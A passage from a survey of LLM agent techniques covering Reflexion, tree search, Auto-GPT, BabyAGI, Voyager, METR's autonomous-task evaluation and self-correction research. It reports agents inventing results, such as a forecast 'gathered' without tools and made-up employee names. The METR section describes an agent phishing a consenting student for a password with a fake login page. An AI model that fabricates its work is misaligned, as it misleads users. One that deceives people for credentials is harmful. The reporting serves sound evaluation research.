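3. After a failure, the self-reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier lessons. It writes a short text about what went wrong and what to do instead.
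4. The harness adds this text to a memory that holds only the latest one to three reflections, so that the context does not overflow.
5. The harness resets the environment, and the actor tries again with the memory in its context.

Shinn and colleagues called this verbal reinforcement. The only lasting change is a paragraph of text, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning a reward changes the model's weights.

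In ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated house, the environment signals when a task is complete but not when an attempt has failed. Shinn and colleagues therefore had the harness end the attempt and ask for a reflection if the agent had repeated the same action and received the same response more than three times in a row, or had taken more than 30 actions. The control agent restarted under the same rule but without a reflection, so both agents had the same chance to retry.

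With reflections, a GPT-3 agent solved 130 of the 134 games (97%) over 12 trials. Without them, it stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials and finished about 22 percentage points lower. A game counted as solved if any trial succeeded, so the 97% is closer to a pass@12 score than to the 71% that ReAct reached in a single attempt with its best prompt. The fair comparison is with the agent that restarted without reflections.

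In one game where a lesson helped, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. In the first trial, it searched six drawers and then found both a mug and a lamp on desk 1. It took the mug, but then planned to search for a lamp and walked to desk 2, which had none. It still wrote that it had found one, tried twice to use it, and got the reply that nothing happened. In its reflection, the agent wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, that the lamp was on desk 1, and that it would go there next time. In the second trial, it went straight to desk 1, picked up the mug and switched on the lamp.

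The diagnosis was partly wrong. The agent had been standing next to the lamp with the mug in its hand, so the order of the search had not caused the failure. The lamp's location was the useful part of the reflection, but only because the reset put the agent back in an identical house. Lessons that carry over to different tasks need another kind of memory, which other researchers developed.

### What told the agent that it had failed

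The evaluator's information differed from task to task, and this affects how much each result means:

| Task | Source of the success signal | Baseline | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 134 games | Completion message from the game, with the rule for failures | about 75% | 97% |
| HotpotQA, 100 questions, GPT-4 | Comparison with the correct answer | 39% | 51% |
| HumanEval, Python | Tests written by the model | 80.1% | 91.0% |
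| HumanEval, 50 hard problems in Rust | Tests written by the model | 60.0% | 68.0% |
| MBPP, Python | Tests written by the model | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| LeetCode, 40 hard problems | Tests written by the model | 7.5% | 15.0% |

The HotpotQA signal is an oracle label, because after each attempt a program checked the agent's answer against the answer key and reported whether it was correct. Even this little information helps, because the agent never changes a correct answer and can rule out a wrong one. One question in the paper's appendix asks whether Jonny Craig or Pete Doherty has been in more bands. The agent answered Doherty and was marked wrong. On its second try it credited both musicians with seven bands, but answered Craig and was marked correct. An agent working for a user normally gets no such feedback, and later researchers made oracle labels a main objection to results like these.

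Shinn and colleagues also tested whether the written reflection added anything to a record of the failure. They gave a chain-of-thought agent the relevant Wikipedia passages along with each question. When it retried a question, one version had its latest failed trajectory in the context, and another had both the trajectory and a reflection on it. Adding the reflection raised accuracy by 8 percentage points. That is only eight more correct answers on 100 questions, but it suggests that an explanation of the failure helps beyond the raw record.

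### HumanEval and tests that the model writes

HumanEval is a set of 164 Python problems that Chen and colleagues wrote by hand to test Codex. They wrote new problems because Codex had been trained on a large part of GitHub, which already contained solutions to many published ones. Each problem gives the first line of a function and a description in English, and the model has to write the rest. One asks for the sum of the odd numbers at even positions in a list. Counting positions from zero, the list 5, 8, 7, 1 gives 5 + 7 = 12. Each problem has an average of 7.7 unit tests.

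With so few tests, a wrong program can pass. A stricter version, HumanEval+, adds about 764 test cases to each problem, according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026). The 2023 scores in this section use the original tests.

Shinn and colleagues had the model write its own tests, up to six per problem, because an agent that retried against the official tests would no longer be measured by pass@1. The agent ran its program on its own tests, reflected on any failures and tried again, then submitted one final program to the official tests. GPT-4 solved 91.0% of the problems this way, compared with 80.1% for a single sample.

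The same method lowered GPT-4's score on MBPP, another set of short Python problems, from 80.1% to 77.1%. The agent stops and submits a program once it passes all the tests the model wrote, and those tests were less reliable on MBPP. Of the programs that passed them, 16.3% were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

An experiment on the 50 hard Rust problems measured the effects of tests and written reflections separately. GPT-4 solved 60% in a single attempt. With reflections but no tests, it solved 52%, because it could not tell when a program was already correct and damaged working code. With tests but no reflections it solved 60%, and with both it solved 68%. Each eight-point change is only four problems, so the effect sizes are uncertain, but the results suggest that the agent needed both tests to detect failures and reflections to explain them.

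### Where reflection stalled

Shinn and colleagues stopped testing Reflexion on WebShop, a simulated online shop, after four trials because the agent was not improving. Its reflections were unhelpful, and it could not vary its searches enough. Reflexion also did not help StarChat-beta, a weaker open model, which solved 26% of HumanEval problems with or without it.

*MAR* (Ozer, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the main experiments and found somewhat smaller gains. On HotpotQA, GPT-3.5 rose from 32% to 44% over five trials, compared with the rise from 34% to 51% that the paper gives for the original. On HumanEval, GPT-4 rose from 81.7% to 89.4%. In some of the HotpotQA failures, the agent gave a correct answer in the wrong format, the program marked it incorrect, and the agent changed it because of the misleading feedback.

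Their logs also show why some retries fail. Reflections often restated the faulty reasoning or justified it with further errors, and rewritten programs still had the same off-by-one mistake. Ozer and colleagues replaced the single critic with several that had different instructions, plus a judge that combined their comments. With GPT-3.5, this scored 3 points higher than Reflexion on HotpotQA and 6 points higher on HumanEval. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) found the same repetition on an open-ended writing task. Reflection raised the pass rate of every model, but when a model failed again, it made the same kind of error about 85% of the time.

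*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) found that simple retries matched both Reflexion and LATS on HumanEval at lower cost.

Reflexion is still used as a baseline and as a starting point for new designs. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) gives a ReAct agent two trials at physics puzzles. Between trials, the agent writes a reflection that must cite specific coordinates, distances or contacts from the failed attempt. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) applies a similar loop to visual puzzles. Each puzzle comes with solved examples, so the agent can check a candidate program exactly without the answer to the test question. If the program fails badly, the agent can give a summary of the failure to new agents, which look for a different pattern. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) goes beyond prompting and trains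 the model to recover from failures, using examples that a verifier has checked.

### Tree of Thoughts: searching before answering

Reflexion and Self-Refine build on one attempt at a time, so a bad start can affect every later attempt. Sampling several answers independently avoids this problem, but no answer benefits from the others. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models*, call the first approach sequential scaling and the second parallel scaling. Tree search combines the two by extending several partial solutions side by side and spending further effort on those that look best.

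Yao, who also led the work on ReAct, developed one such method with Yu and other colleagues. In *Tree of Thoughts* (2023), the model searches over thoughts without acting on an environment. They tested it on the Game of 24, where a player must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model might propose 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. In a separate call, the model rates each proposal as sure, maybe or impossible. The program keeps the five best partial solutions and asks the model for the next step from each. Here 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24.

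On 100 hard games, GPT-4 solved 4% with a single chain of thought and 74% with the search. About 60% of the chains had already gone wrong after the first equation, which a model that writes from left to right cannot go back and change. In a fairer comparison, GPT-4 wrote 100 independent chains per game and solved 49%, counting a game as solved if any chain succeeded. The search generated slightly fewer tokens than the 100 chains but cost more, at $0.74 per game against $0.47. With feedback on wrong equations and up to ten revisions, GPT-4 solved 27%.

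The choice of model still made a large difference. GPT-3.5 solved only 19% of the games with the same search. The quality of the proposed steps mattered more than the quality of the ratings. The success rate was 64% when GPT-4 proposed the steps and GPT-3.5 rated them, but only 31% with the roles reversed.

### Language Agent Tree Search

Tree of Thoughts relies on what the model already knows. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, extended the search to agents that act and receive observations. They adapted Monte Carlo tree search, a method that programs for games such as Go use to decide which moves to explore. Each node $s$ in the tree holds the task and the actions and observations so far, and each branch is a possible next action. LATS repeats six operations:

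1. Selection starts at the root and follows the most promising branch at each level until it reaches a node with no children.
2. Expansion samples several actions from the model at that node, usually five, and carries out each one. Every resulting observation creates a new child node.
3. Evaluation gives each child a value.
4. Simulation continues from the best child, sampling and scoring new actions at each step, until the attempt ends.
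5. Backpropagation uses the result to update the value of every node on the path.
6. Reflection follows a failed attempt. The model writes what went wrong, and this text goes into the context for later actions and evaluations.

The search ends when an attempt succeeds or the budget runs out. For evaluation, LATS combines two scores:

$$V(s) = \lambda \, \text{LM}(s) + (1-\lambda)\, \text{SC}(s).$$

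The model produces the first by reading the trajectory, including the latest observation, and rating how likely it is to be correct. The second is higher for actions that the model proposes repeatedly from the same point, on the same principle as the majority vote over chains of thought. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 for HotpotQA and 0.8 for programming and shopping.

Selection cannot simply follow the highest value, because an early estimate may be wrong. LATS chooses the child with the highest

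$$\text{UCT}(s) = V(s) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(p)}{N(s)}},$$

where $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the child, $N(p)$ is the number of visits to its parent and $w$ sets how much the search explores. The second term is larger for children that the search has seldom visited. After an attempt with reward $r$, each node on the path gets one more visit and a new average:

$$V(s) = \frac{V_{\text{old}}(s)\,(N(s)-1) + r}{N(s)}.$$

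Suppose a parent has ten visits and $w = 1$. Child A has a value of 0.7 after six visits, and child B has 0.5 after two. Their UCT scores are about 1.32 and 1.57, so the search tries B despite its lower value. If that attempt fails, with a reward of 0, B's value drops to $(0.5 \times 2 + 0)/3$, or about 0.33. The scores are then about 1.33 for A and 1.23 for B, so the search returns to A.

### What the search added

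On HotpotQA, Zhou and colleagues again used the correct answers as the signal. Every method learned whether a submitted answer was right and could continue if it was not. GPT-3.5 got these percentages of 100 questions right:

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| ReAct, one attempt | 32 |
| ReAct, 50 attempts | 38 |
| ReAct, 250 attempts | 42 |
| Reflexion | 51 |
| LATS, 50 attempts, one action per expansion | 48 |
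| LATS, 50 attempts, five actions per expansion | 63 |
| The same LATS without reflections | 58 |
| The same LATS with a simpler depth-first search | 42 |
| The same LATS without the model's ratings | 37 |
| LATS after first trying to answer without lookups | 71 |

Plain retries helped a little here, whereas Shinn and colleagues had found that retrying solved none of the HotpotQA questions that the agent had first failed. LATS with five actions per expansion takes up to 250 samples at each depth, so ReAct with 250 attempts is the closest match in the table. LATS scored 21 points higher, so its search made much better use of the same oracle. That gap doesn't measure how often LATS would be right for a user who can't confirm the answer.

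Most of the gain came from rating partial attempts and choosing which to continue. Removing the ratings lowered the score by 26 points, while removing the reflections lowered it by only 5, although Reflexion alone had scored 19 points above ReAct. Zhou and colleagues suggest that search and reflection correct wrong answers to many of the same questions.

For programming, LATS searched without an answer key, scoring each program by the share of the model's own tests it passed. Each action was a complete program, so LATS skipped the simulation step. After at most eight rounds of five programs, it submitted the one with the highest value to the official HumanEval tests. GPT-3.5 passed 83.8% of the problems this way, compared with 68.1% for Reflexion and 56.9% for ReAct. With a search over up to 40 programs per problem, the weaker model thus did slightly better than GPT-4 with a single sample,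 which passed 80.1%. GPT-4 with LATS reached 92.7%, only 1.7 points, or about three problems, above Reflexion.

WebShop scores each purchase by how many of the requested features it has, and LATS used this score as its reward. On 50 requests, LATS averaged 75.9, compared with 64.2 for Reflexion and 59.1 for the best of 30 ReAct attempts. The gap in fully correct purchases was smaller, at 38% for LATS, 35% for Reflexion and 32% for ReAct, so the search mostly helped by finding products closer to the request.

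These gains take a lot of computation. LATS used an average of about 173,000 tokens on each HotpotQA question it solved. Zhou and colleagues recommend it for hard tasks such as programming, or where performance matters more than efficiency.

LATS also needs an environment that can return to an earlier state, because copying back the earlier text restores only the model's context. Returning is easy with a Wikipedia search, a program in a test sandbox or a simulated shop, but impossible after an agent has sent an email or placed an order that the seller won't cancel. Reflexion has a similar limit, since it restarts each task from the beginning, but LATS has to return to many points within an attempt. It also carries out several alternative actions at each point, so an irreversible action may do harm even if the search later rejects it.

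## Agents that choose their own next task (2023)

ReAct, Reflexion and LATS all start from a task that a person has written, such as a question or a shopping request. In spring 2023, two small software projects gave a model a broad goal and let it decide what to do next. Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT on March 30, and Yohei Nakajima, a partner at a venture capital firm, released BabyAGI on April 2. Both projects called existing models such as GPT-4 in a loop that could run forever. Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy* pointed out that month that neither project trained a model.

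### BabyAGI: a task list that the model writes

Nakajima told Fast Company Middle East that he copied his own working day, in which he does the first thing on his list, adds tasks as they come up and reorders them at night. Nakajima (2023), in *babyagi*, cut the idea down to 140 lines of code, which repeat four steps:

1. The program takes the first task off the list.
2. The model carries out the task, with the overall objective and some information about earlier tasks in its context.
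3. The program stores the result in a vector database, which finds texts by similarity of meaning.
4. The model proposes new tasks in light of the result and then puts the whole list in order.

No step checks whether the agent has met the objective. The task list also tends to grow, because each round removes one task but may add several, and the reordering prompt includes an instruction not to remove any.

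LangChain, which makes a software library for building agents, describes BabyAGI in its *BabyAGI User Guide* as an agent that can "pretend to execute tasks". The guide includes a short run of LangChain's own version, in which an agent with no tools was asked to write a weather report for San Francisco. In the first round the agent made a to-do list. In the second it reported that it had "gathered" a forecast of 55 to 68 degrees Fahrenheit, which it had invented, and the list grew from five tasks to nine. In the third it gave a range of 60 to 70 degrees. The two ranges differ because this version put only the names of finished tasks, not their results, into the context for the next task. The run then reached the user's limit of three rounds, and the agent had not written the report.

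Users soon connected BabyAGI to real tools. According to Gizmodo's *BabyAGI is the little infant that could*, some got it to simplify and test code, but only with a lot of help and trial and error.

### Auto-GPT: goals, commands and stored text

Auto-GPT had about 7,300 lines of code and came with tools. Weng (2023) reproduced its prompt, which gave the model a name, up to five goals from the user and 20 commands. The model could search the web, write files, run Python programs, start other agents, send a tweet or declare the task complete. Each reply had to contain a thought, the reasoning behind it, a plan, some self-criticism and one command. This was ReAct's loop with a plan and a critique added to every step. Corin (2023), in *Auto-GPT*, gave it a task about an investment portfolio. Its first thought was that it needed information on the state of the market, and it chose to start with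 a Google search.

Long runs did not fit in the model's context. The prompt gave the model a short-term memory limit of about 4,000 words and instructed it to save important information to files. The program also stored earlier steps and retrieved the ones most similar to the current situation. LangChain identified this as the main difference from earlier agents, which kept every step in the context. LangChain had also noticed that ReAct-style agents sometimes lost track of their objective after a few steps, and suggested that BabyAGI's explicit list might help.

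By default, the user had to approve each of Auto-GPT's commands. A "continuous mode" removed this check, but the project's documentation (Significant Gravitas, *Auto-GPT*) advised against using it because the agent might run forever or do things the user would not have allowed.

### Expectations and failures

Richards's first demonstration was an agent meant to run businesses "with the sole goal of increasing your net worth". When Auto-GPT gained the ability to run its own code, he wrote that it could now "recursively debug, develop and self-improve", in a post that Gizmodo reprinted. Joshua Browder, head of DoNotPay, announced that he had given Auto-GPT access to his bank account and email and was $217.85 better off. New Atlas' *The insane promise* treated the announcement as good marketing for his company. Within a week, 44,000 people had starred the project on the code-sharing site GitHub,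 according to *Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Xiao, 2023). Nakajima was more modest and wrote that the name BabyAGI did not mean that the program was artificial general intelligence (AGI).

Auto-GPT could revise a script after an error, which is self-improvement within a task. It carried little from one run to the next because, by default, it erased its searchable memory at the start of each run. The files it had written remained.

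Users reported similar problems with both programs. Sequoia Capital, an investment firm, wrote that agents repeated the same task in a loop, or invented a step and got stuck because "there is little external feedback". Weng found that models struggled to adjust their plans after unexpected errors and often broke the required format, so these projects devoted much of their code to parsing model output. Users also complained about cost, since every step required another paid call to the model, and Significant Gravitas listed "Quite expensive to run" among Auto-GPT's limitations. Xiao judged Auto-GPT unsuitable for real-world use. These writers were reporting impressions and did not count how often runs succeeded.

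### Voyager: tasks, skills and checks

In *VOYAGER*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built an agent that also chose its own tasks but checked each one before moving on. It played Minecraft, a game where players gather materials and craft them into tools for mining better materials. GPT-4 controlled the character by writing short programs, and its weights did not change.

An automatic curriculum picked the tasks. GPT-4 received the character's inventory and surroundings, lists of completed and failed tasks, and the goal of discovering as many different things as possible. It then proposed one task that was new but not too hard. In a desert, for instance, it might suggest collecting sand and cactus before looking for iron.

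GPT-4 then had up to four rounds to write a working program for the task, with three kinds of feedback:

- Messages from the game reported what was missing, for example that the character needed two more planks to make a stick.
- Execution errors showed faults in the code. When GPT-4 tried to craft an "acacia axe", the error said that no such item existed, and it switched to a wooden axe.
- In self-verification, a separate GPT-4 call looked at the character's state, decided whether the task was done and suggested a fix if it was not. When the character had the materials for a pickaxe but no pickaxe, this call marked the task as failed and gave the recipe.

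If the program passed, it went into a skill library. If all four rounds failed, the curriculum recorded the failure and proposed something else.

One of the skills that Wang and colleagues print, for smelting five pieces of raw iron, shows how a skill enters the library and how later programs use it:

1. The curriculum proposes the task in a short phrase of the form "Smelt [quantity] [item]".
2. GPT-3.5 writes general advice on how to do it. The system turns this advice, together with feedback from the game, into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then retrieves the five stored skills whose descriptions have the closest embeddings.
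3. GPT-4 writes the program with those skills in its context. If the character has no furnace, the program calls `craftFurnace`, a skill from an earlier task. It then finds a free spot, places the furnace and smelts the iron with coal.
4. The game runs the program, and self-verification checks the inventory.
5. GPT-3.5 writes a description of the new skill, and the system stores the program under the embedding of that description, where later tasks can find it.

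Because the program called `craftFurnace`, GPT-4 didn't have to work out how to make a furnace again. But the new skill is less general than the prompt specified. It always smelts five pieces and never checks that the character has any iron or coal, so a later program that calls it may need more repair. Retrieval was more reliable, with the right skill among the top five results for 96.5% of 309 test samples.

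### How much each part of Voyager added

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 prompting iterations, 3.3 times as many as Auto-GPT, the best of the other agents. ReAct found two to four items per run and Reflexion five. The next table shows the average number of iterations each agent needed to make its first tool of each material, over three runs:

| Agent | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
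| ReAct | never | never | never | never |
| Reflexion | never | never | never | never |
| Auto-GPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | never |
| Voyager without the skill library | 7 | 9 | 29 | never |
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102, in one run of three |

The comparison's setup favours Voyager. Wang and colleagues had to adapt the other agents to Minecraft, and they told each one only to explore and get as many items as possible. ReAct and Reflexion had no way to break this goal into smaller tasks. The Auto-GPT row is also doubtful, because it counts iron tools in all three runs, while the paper's list of items collected in one run includes no tools.

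Removing parts of Voyager gives better evidence of what each part contributes. When tasks came in random order, the agent discovered 93% fewer items, since it might be asked to make a diamond tool before it had a wooden one. Without self-verification, it discovered 73% fewer. Without the skill library, it did well at first but levelled off later.

The choice of model mattered as much as most of these parts. Voyager found 5.7 times as many items with GPT-4 writing the code as with GPT-3.5. Even with the curriculum, library and checks, the GPT-3.5 version would therefore have found about 11 items, fewer than the average of 19 for Auto-GPT, which used GPT-4 to plan its tasks.

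To test whether the skills carried over, Wang and colleagues put the agents in a new world with an empty inventory and gave them four new tasks, with three attempts at each and a limit of 50 iterations. GPT-4 split each task into steps for both Voyager and Auto-GPT, so the curriculum played no part. These are the successes out of three, with the average number of iterations in brackets:

| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
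|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, Reflexion or Auto-GPT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Auto-GPT with Voyager's library | 1 (39) | 1 (30) | 0 | 2 (30) |
| Voyager without the library | 2 (36) | 3 (30) | 3 (27) | 3 (26) |
| Voyager | 3 (19) | 3 (18) | 3 (21) | 3 (18) |

Voyager's library of past solutions mainly saved time. Voyager succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts without the library and in all 12 with it, and the library reduced the number of iterations needed by about a third. Auto-GPT succeeded in only four of 12 attempts even with the library. It received the same game messages and execution errors as Voyager but had no self-verification, so it treated a step as complete if the code ran without an error. Checking the result therefore seems to have mattered more than remembering past solutions, although three attempts per task is a small sample.

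### What Minecraft supplied

Voyager could easily recover from its mistakes in Minecraft, whereas mistakes in office work often can't be undone. When Voyager's character died, it came back to life nearby with all its possessions.

Wang and colleagues had also added error messages to the control functions, so after a failed attempt to craft an iron chestplate, the agent learned that it needed seven more ingots. A website, by contrast, may respond to a mistake with a generic error page or nothing at all.

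Success was also easy to check because, unlike market research or writing a business plan, most tasks left an item in the inventory. The researchers set the curriculum to avoid building, placing, planting and trading, since the agent could not see the screen to confirm the result. The agent built a house only when people looked at the structure and told it what to fix.

Even so, self-verification sometimes failed to count spider string as proof that the character had killed a spider, and the curriculum sometimes included items that do not exist in the game, such as a copper sword. Later researchers built stores of skills and notes for other kinds of work, where such checks are harder to obtain.

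### The first tests on realistic tasks

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues tested agents of this kind outside a game in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (December 2023). They worked at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and wanted to know how close agents were to earning money, copying themselves to new computers and adapting to setbacks without human help. They built three agents on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, and gave each the same 12 tasks. All four agents could run commands on a computer, and three could also browse the web and pass subtasks to fresh copies of themselves.

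A person watched each run and stepped in before any action that would affect the outside world. When a model refused a task, that person changed the refusal to a statement that the model would make a plan, because the study measured what the agents could do, not whether they would refuse.

The four agents completed 9 of 48 runs. All four found a password in a file system, two made a phone call through an online service, two looked up an election figure on Wikipedia, and one listed the most-read BBC articles. None completed any of the other eight tasks, which included creating a Bitcoin wallet, counting the dogs in a picture and setting up a language model on a rented server. Agents in 2026 finish much longer tasks than these.

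The most successful agent, which completed four tasks, also tried to obtain a student's university password with a fraudulent email. The student had agreed to take part, and the researchers intercepted the messages. Over more than a hundred actions, the agent made errors that it never caught. When it delegated the research to a copy of itself, it left out the student's university, so the copy researched someone else with the same name. The agent then built a fake login page from its own summary of the real one, and the fake page looked nothing like the original. Finally, it got stuck clicking the wrong part of a web-hosting site.

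Other runs failed in ways that users of Auto-GPT would have recognised. One agent made up the names and email addresses of a company's new employees. Another decided that its login details were invalid. One of the four agents got stuck in a repetitive loop in more than half of its failed tasks. Kinniment and colleagues thought that small changes to the sampling might affect this. Their agents always used the most likely next token, the same setting that Yao and colleagues had suspected of causing loops in ReAct. Each agent tried each task only once, so the study did not measure how much retries would have helped.

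The agents recovered from some mistakes, especially when an error message was informative, which fits Voyager's results in Minecraft. Kinniment and colleagues warned that better harnesses or further training could soon produce much more capable agents. One possible early sign was that the public version of GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than a version from before its final training, although the earlier version also had a shorter context.

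## Self-correction without outside feedback (2023–2026)

Voyager's game reported what was missing after a failed attempt, and Reflexion retried HotpotQA questions only after a program had checked its answer against the key. Many tasks provide no such feedback, so an agent can only reread its own work. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested what revision achieves without feedback, which they called intrinsic self-correction. They began by asking why, if a model can correct its answer by looking again, it doesn't give the right answer the first time.

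### Three objections to the early results

In their experiments, a model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems and then answered again, for up to two rounds. Earlier researchers had used oracle labels in this loop, so the model revised only its wrong answers. Huang and colleagues ran the loop with and without the labels on school mathematics (GSM8K), everyday questions with five options (CommonSenseQA) and HotpotQA without access to Wikipedia. These are the percentages correct:

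| Model and test | First answer | Revised, with labels | Revised twice, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Without the labels, every gain became a loss. GPT-4 was tested on only 200 GSM8K questions, so its drop from 95.5% to 89.0% amounts to 13 questions, but accuracy fell in all six rows.

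When labels show which answers are wrong, even random guessing can raise the score on a five-option test. If GPT-3.5 had replaced each wrong CommonSenseQA answer with a random pick from the remaining options, and repeated this once if the new answer was also wrong, it would have corrected about half of its errors and scored about 88%. Its actual score with labels was 89.7%, so the gain is little evidence that it reasoned about its mistakes.

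Without labels, the model has to judge its own answers. GPT-3.5 kept its answer on 74.7% of the GSM8K problems, and when it changed an answer, it more often introduced an error than corrected one. In one problem that it did correct, Christina invites 16 guests and needs 0.75 gift bags for each, at $2 a bag, because a quarter of them will not come. GPT-3.5 first applied the one-quarter reduction twice, which gave 9 bags and $18, but on review it corrected the answer to 12 bags and $24. In another problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day for 30 days, at four for $5. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75, but when the prompt asked it to find problems, it reported a mistake in the calculation.

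The next objection concerned the number of responses used in multi-agent debate, where several copies of a model read and criticise one another's answers. Huang and colleagues repeated an earlier debate experiment with three copies of GPT-3.5 on the full GSM8K test. After two rounds, which took nine responses per problem, the debate scored 83.0%, while a plain majority vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%. The debate beat only the single-response baseline, which scored 76.7% with a ninth of the responses.

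Huang and colleagues' last objection was that some first prompts had left out part of the task. In Self-Refine's test with required words, the first prompt did not clearly ask for all of them, and the feedback step then pointed out the missing ones. With these prompts, a later version of GPT-3.5 included 53.0% of the words at first and 61.1% after self-correction. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement in the first prompt, the model included 81.8% at once, and the same self-correction step lowered this to 75.1%. Much of the original gain had therefore come from explaining the task properly, which takes no extra work if done in the first prompt.

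### Counting repairs and damage

Revision changes a score only when it turns a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. The net gain on $N$ questions is therefore

$$\Delta = \frac{\#(\text{wrong} \to \text{right}) - \#(\text{right} \to \text{wrong})}{N}.$$

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, counted how often five newer models repaired wrong answers and how often they spoiled correct ones. On Boolean satisfiability, a logic puzzle with answers that are easy to check, Claude Haiku 4.5 repaired wrong answers to 17.9% of the problems and spoiled none, a net gain of 17.9 points. On the multiple-choice part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a set of difficult reasoning puzzles, it repaired 12.75% and spoiled 13.25%. The net loss was only half a point, but revision changed the correctness of about a quarter of the answers.

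Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the same identity in terms of rates. If $A_0$ is the accuracy of the first answers, $R$ the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and $H$ the share of right answers that it spoils, then

$$\Delta = (1 - A_0)\,R - A_0\,H.$$

The more accurate a model's first answers are, the more right answers it can lose by revising them. A model that is right 90% of the time and changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones loses 4.5 points, so it must repair 45% of its wrong answers to break even. At the same 5% loss rate, a model that is right half the time needs to repair only 5% of its wrong answers. Oracle labels set $H$ to zero, so any repair is a gain.

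### Neutral prompts, tools and training

In *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) argued that Huang and colleagues' prompts had pushed the models into changing good answers. In one example, GPT-3.5 chose "field" when asked where to find a snake in tall grass. Told to find problems with this answer, it switched to "tropical forest" on the grounds that snakes also live in forests. When asked instead to verify whether "field" was the most appropriate answer, it kept it. Liu and colleagues recommended neutral prompts like the second one and a temperature of zero, at which a model picks the most likely next token instead of sampling.

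Under these conditions, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA no longer fell to 41.8%, but it rose only from 75.9% to at most 76.5%, or seven more right answers out of 1,221. Huang and colleagues had also tested Llama 2, an open model from Meta, at temperature zero with a neutral prompt stating that the answer might be correct or incorrect. Its accuracy on CommonSenseQA still fell from 64.0% to 37.5% after one round of revision.

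*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the field and found that researchers had used "self-correction" to cover different questions. Some asked whether a model can improve its best first answer by itself, and some whether it can do so with outside information. Others asked whether the final result beats other methods, which requires a comparison with strong baselines such as voting. An experiment that answers one of these questions may be irrelevant to the others.

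The survey calls a test fair if the model's first answer was its best effort, made with everything available to the correction step. A system that uses a search engine only to check its answer fails this condition, because it could have searched before answering. A system that runs its code to check it meets the condition, because a program must be written before it can be run. The survey classes tests that use oracle labels as unrealistic. By these standards, Reflexion's experiments on games and programming are fair tests of correction with outside information, but its HotpotQA experiments are unrealistic.

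Kamoi and colleagues reviewed work up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets a model correct itself on general tasks. They made an exception for tasks unusually well suited to self-correction, such as questions whose answer is a list that the model can check item by item. They identified feedback as the bottleneck, because models struggle to detect their own mistakes. Tyen and colleagues, cited by Zhang, found that models can often fix an error once they are shown where it is.

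Tools can supply the missing feedback. In CRITIC, a method Gou and colleagues published in 2023, a model checks its draft with a search engine or a code interpreter and revises it based on the results. Kamoi and colleagues count this as a fair demonstration of correction with outside information. They list the same method without its tools among the negative results, on mathematics, HotpotQA and making text less toxic. The model was asked to criticise itself in both versions, so the comparison suggests that CRITIC's benefit came from the tools.

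SCoRe, by Kumar and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning to train a model to correct its answers over several turns. The model then needs no tool or label when a user asks a question, so its correction is intrinsic during use. Training still requires an outside signal, because a reward has to distinguish good corrections from bad ones. Kamoi and colleagues had already concluded that fine-tuning on large amounts of data can produce self-correction. This is compatible with the negative results of 2023, which came from experiments that prompted models without training them to self-correct.

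### Where revision helped in 2026

In June 2026, Stav and colleagues returned to prompting alone, with newer models and tasks where they expected a second look to help. The clearest case is Boolean satisfiability (SAT). The model receives a list of conditions such as "$x_{17}$ is true or $x_{18}$ is false" and must make each variable true or false so that every condition holds. One problem has 19 variables and 40 conditions. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one takes only a pass through the list.

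The other tests were BBEH, multiple-choice questions from the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), and three word games. In Codenames, for instance, the model gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to three of six words. For SAT and the games, the model checked and revised its answer in a single step. For BBEH and HLE, it first wrote a critique and then a new answer. The table shows the scores before and after revision, as percentages in the first five rows and game points in the last two:

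| Task | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 34.6 → 65.0 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 60.7 → 82.9 | 97.0 → 100 |
| BBEH, short answers | 17.0 → 25.7 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 80.9 → 82.3 |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 27.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 84.0 → 85.1 |
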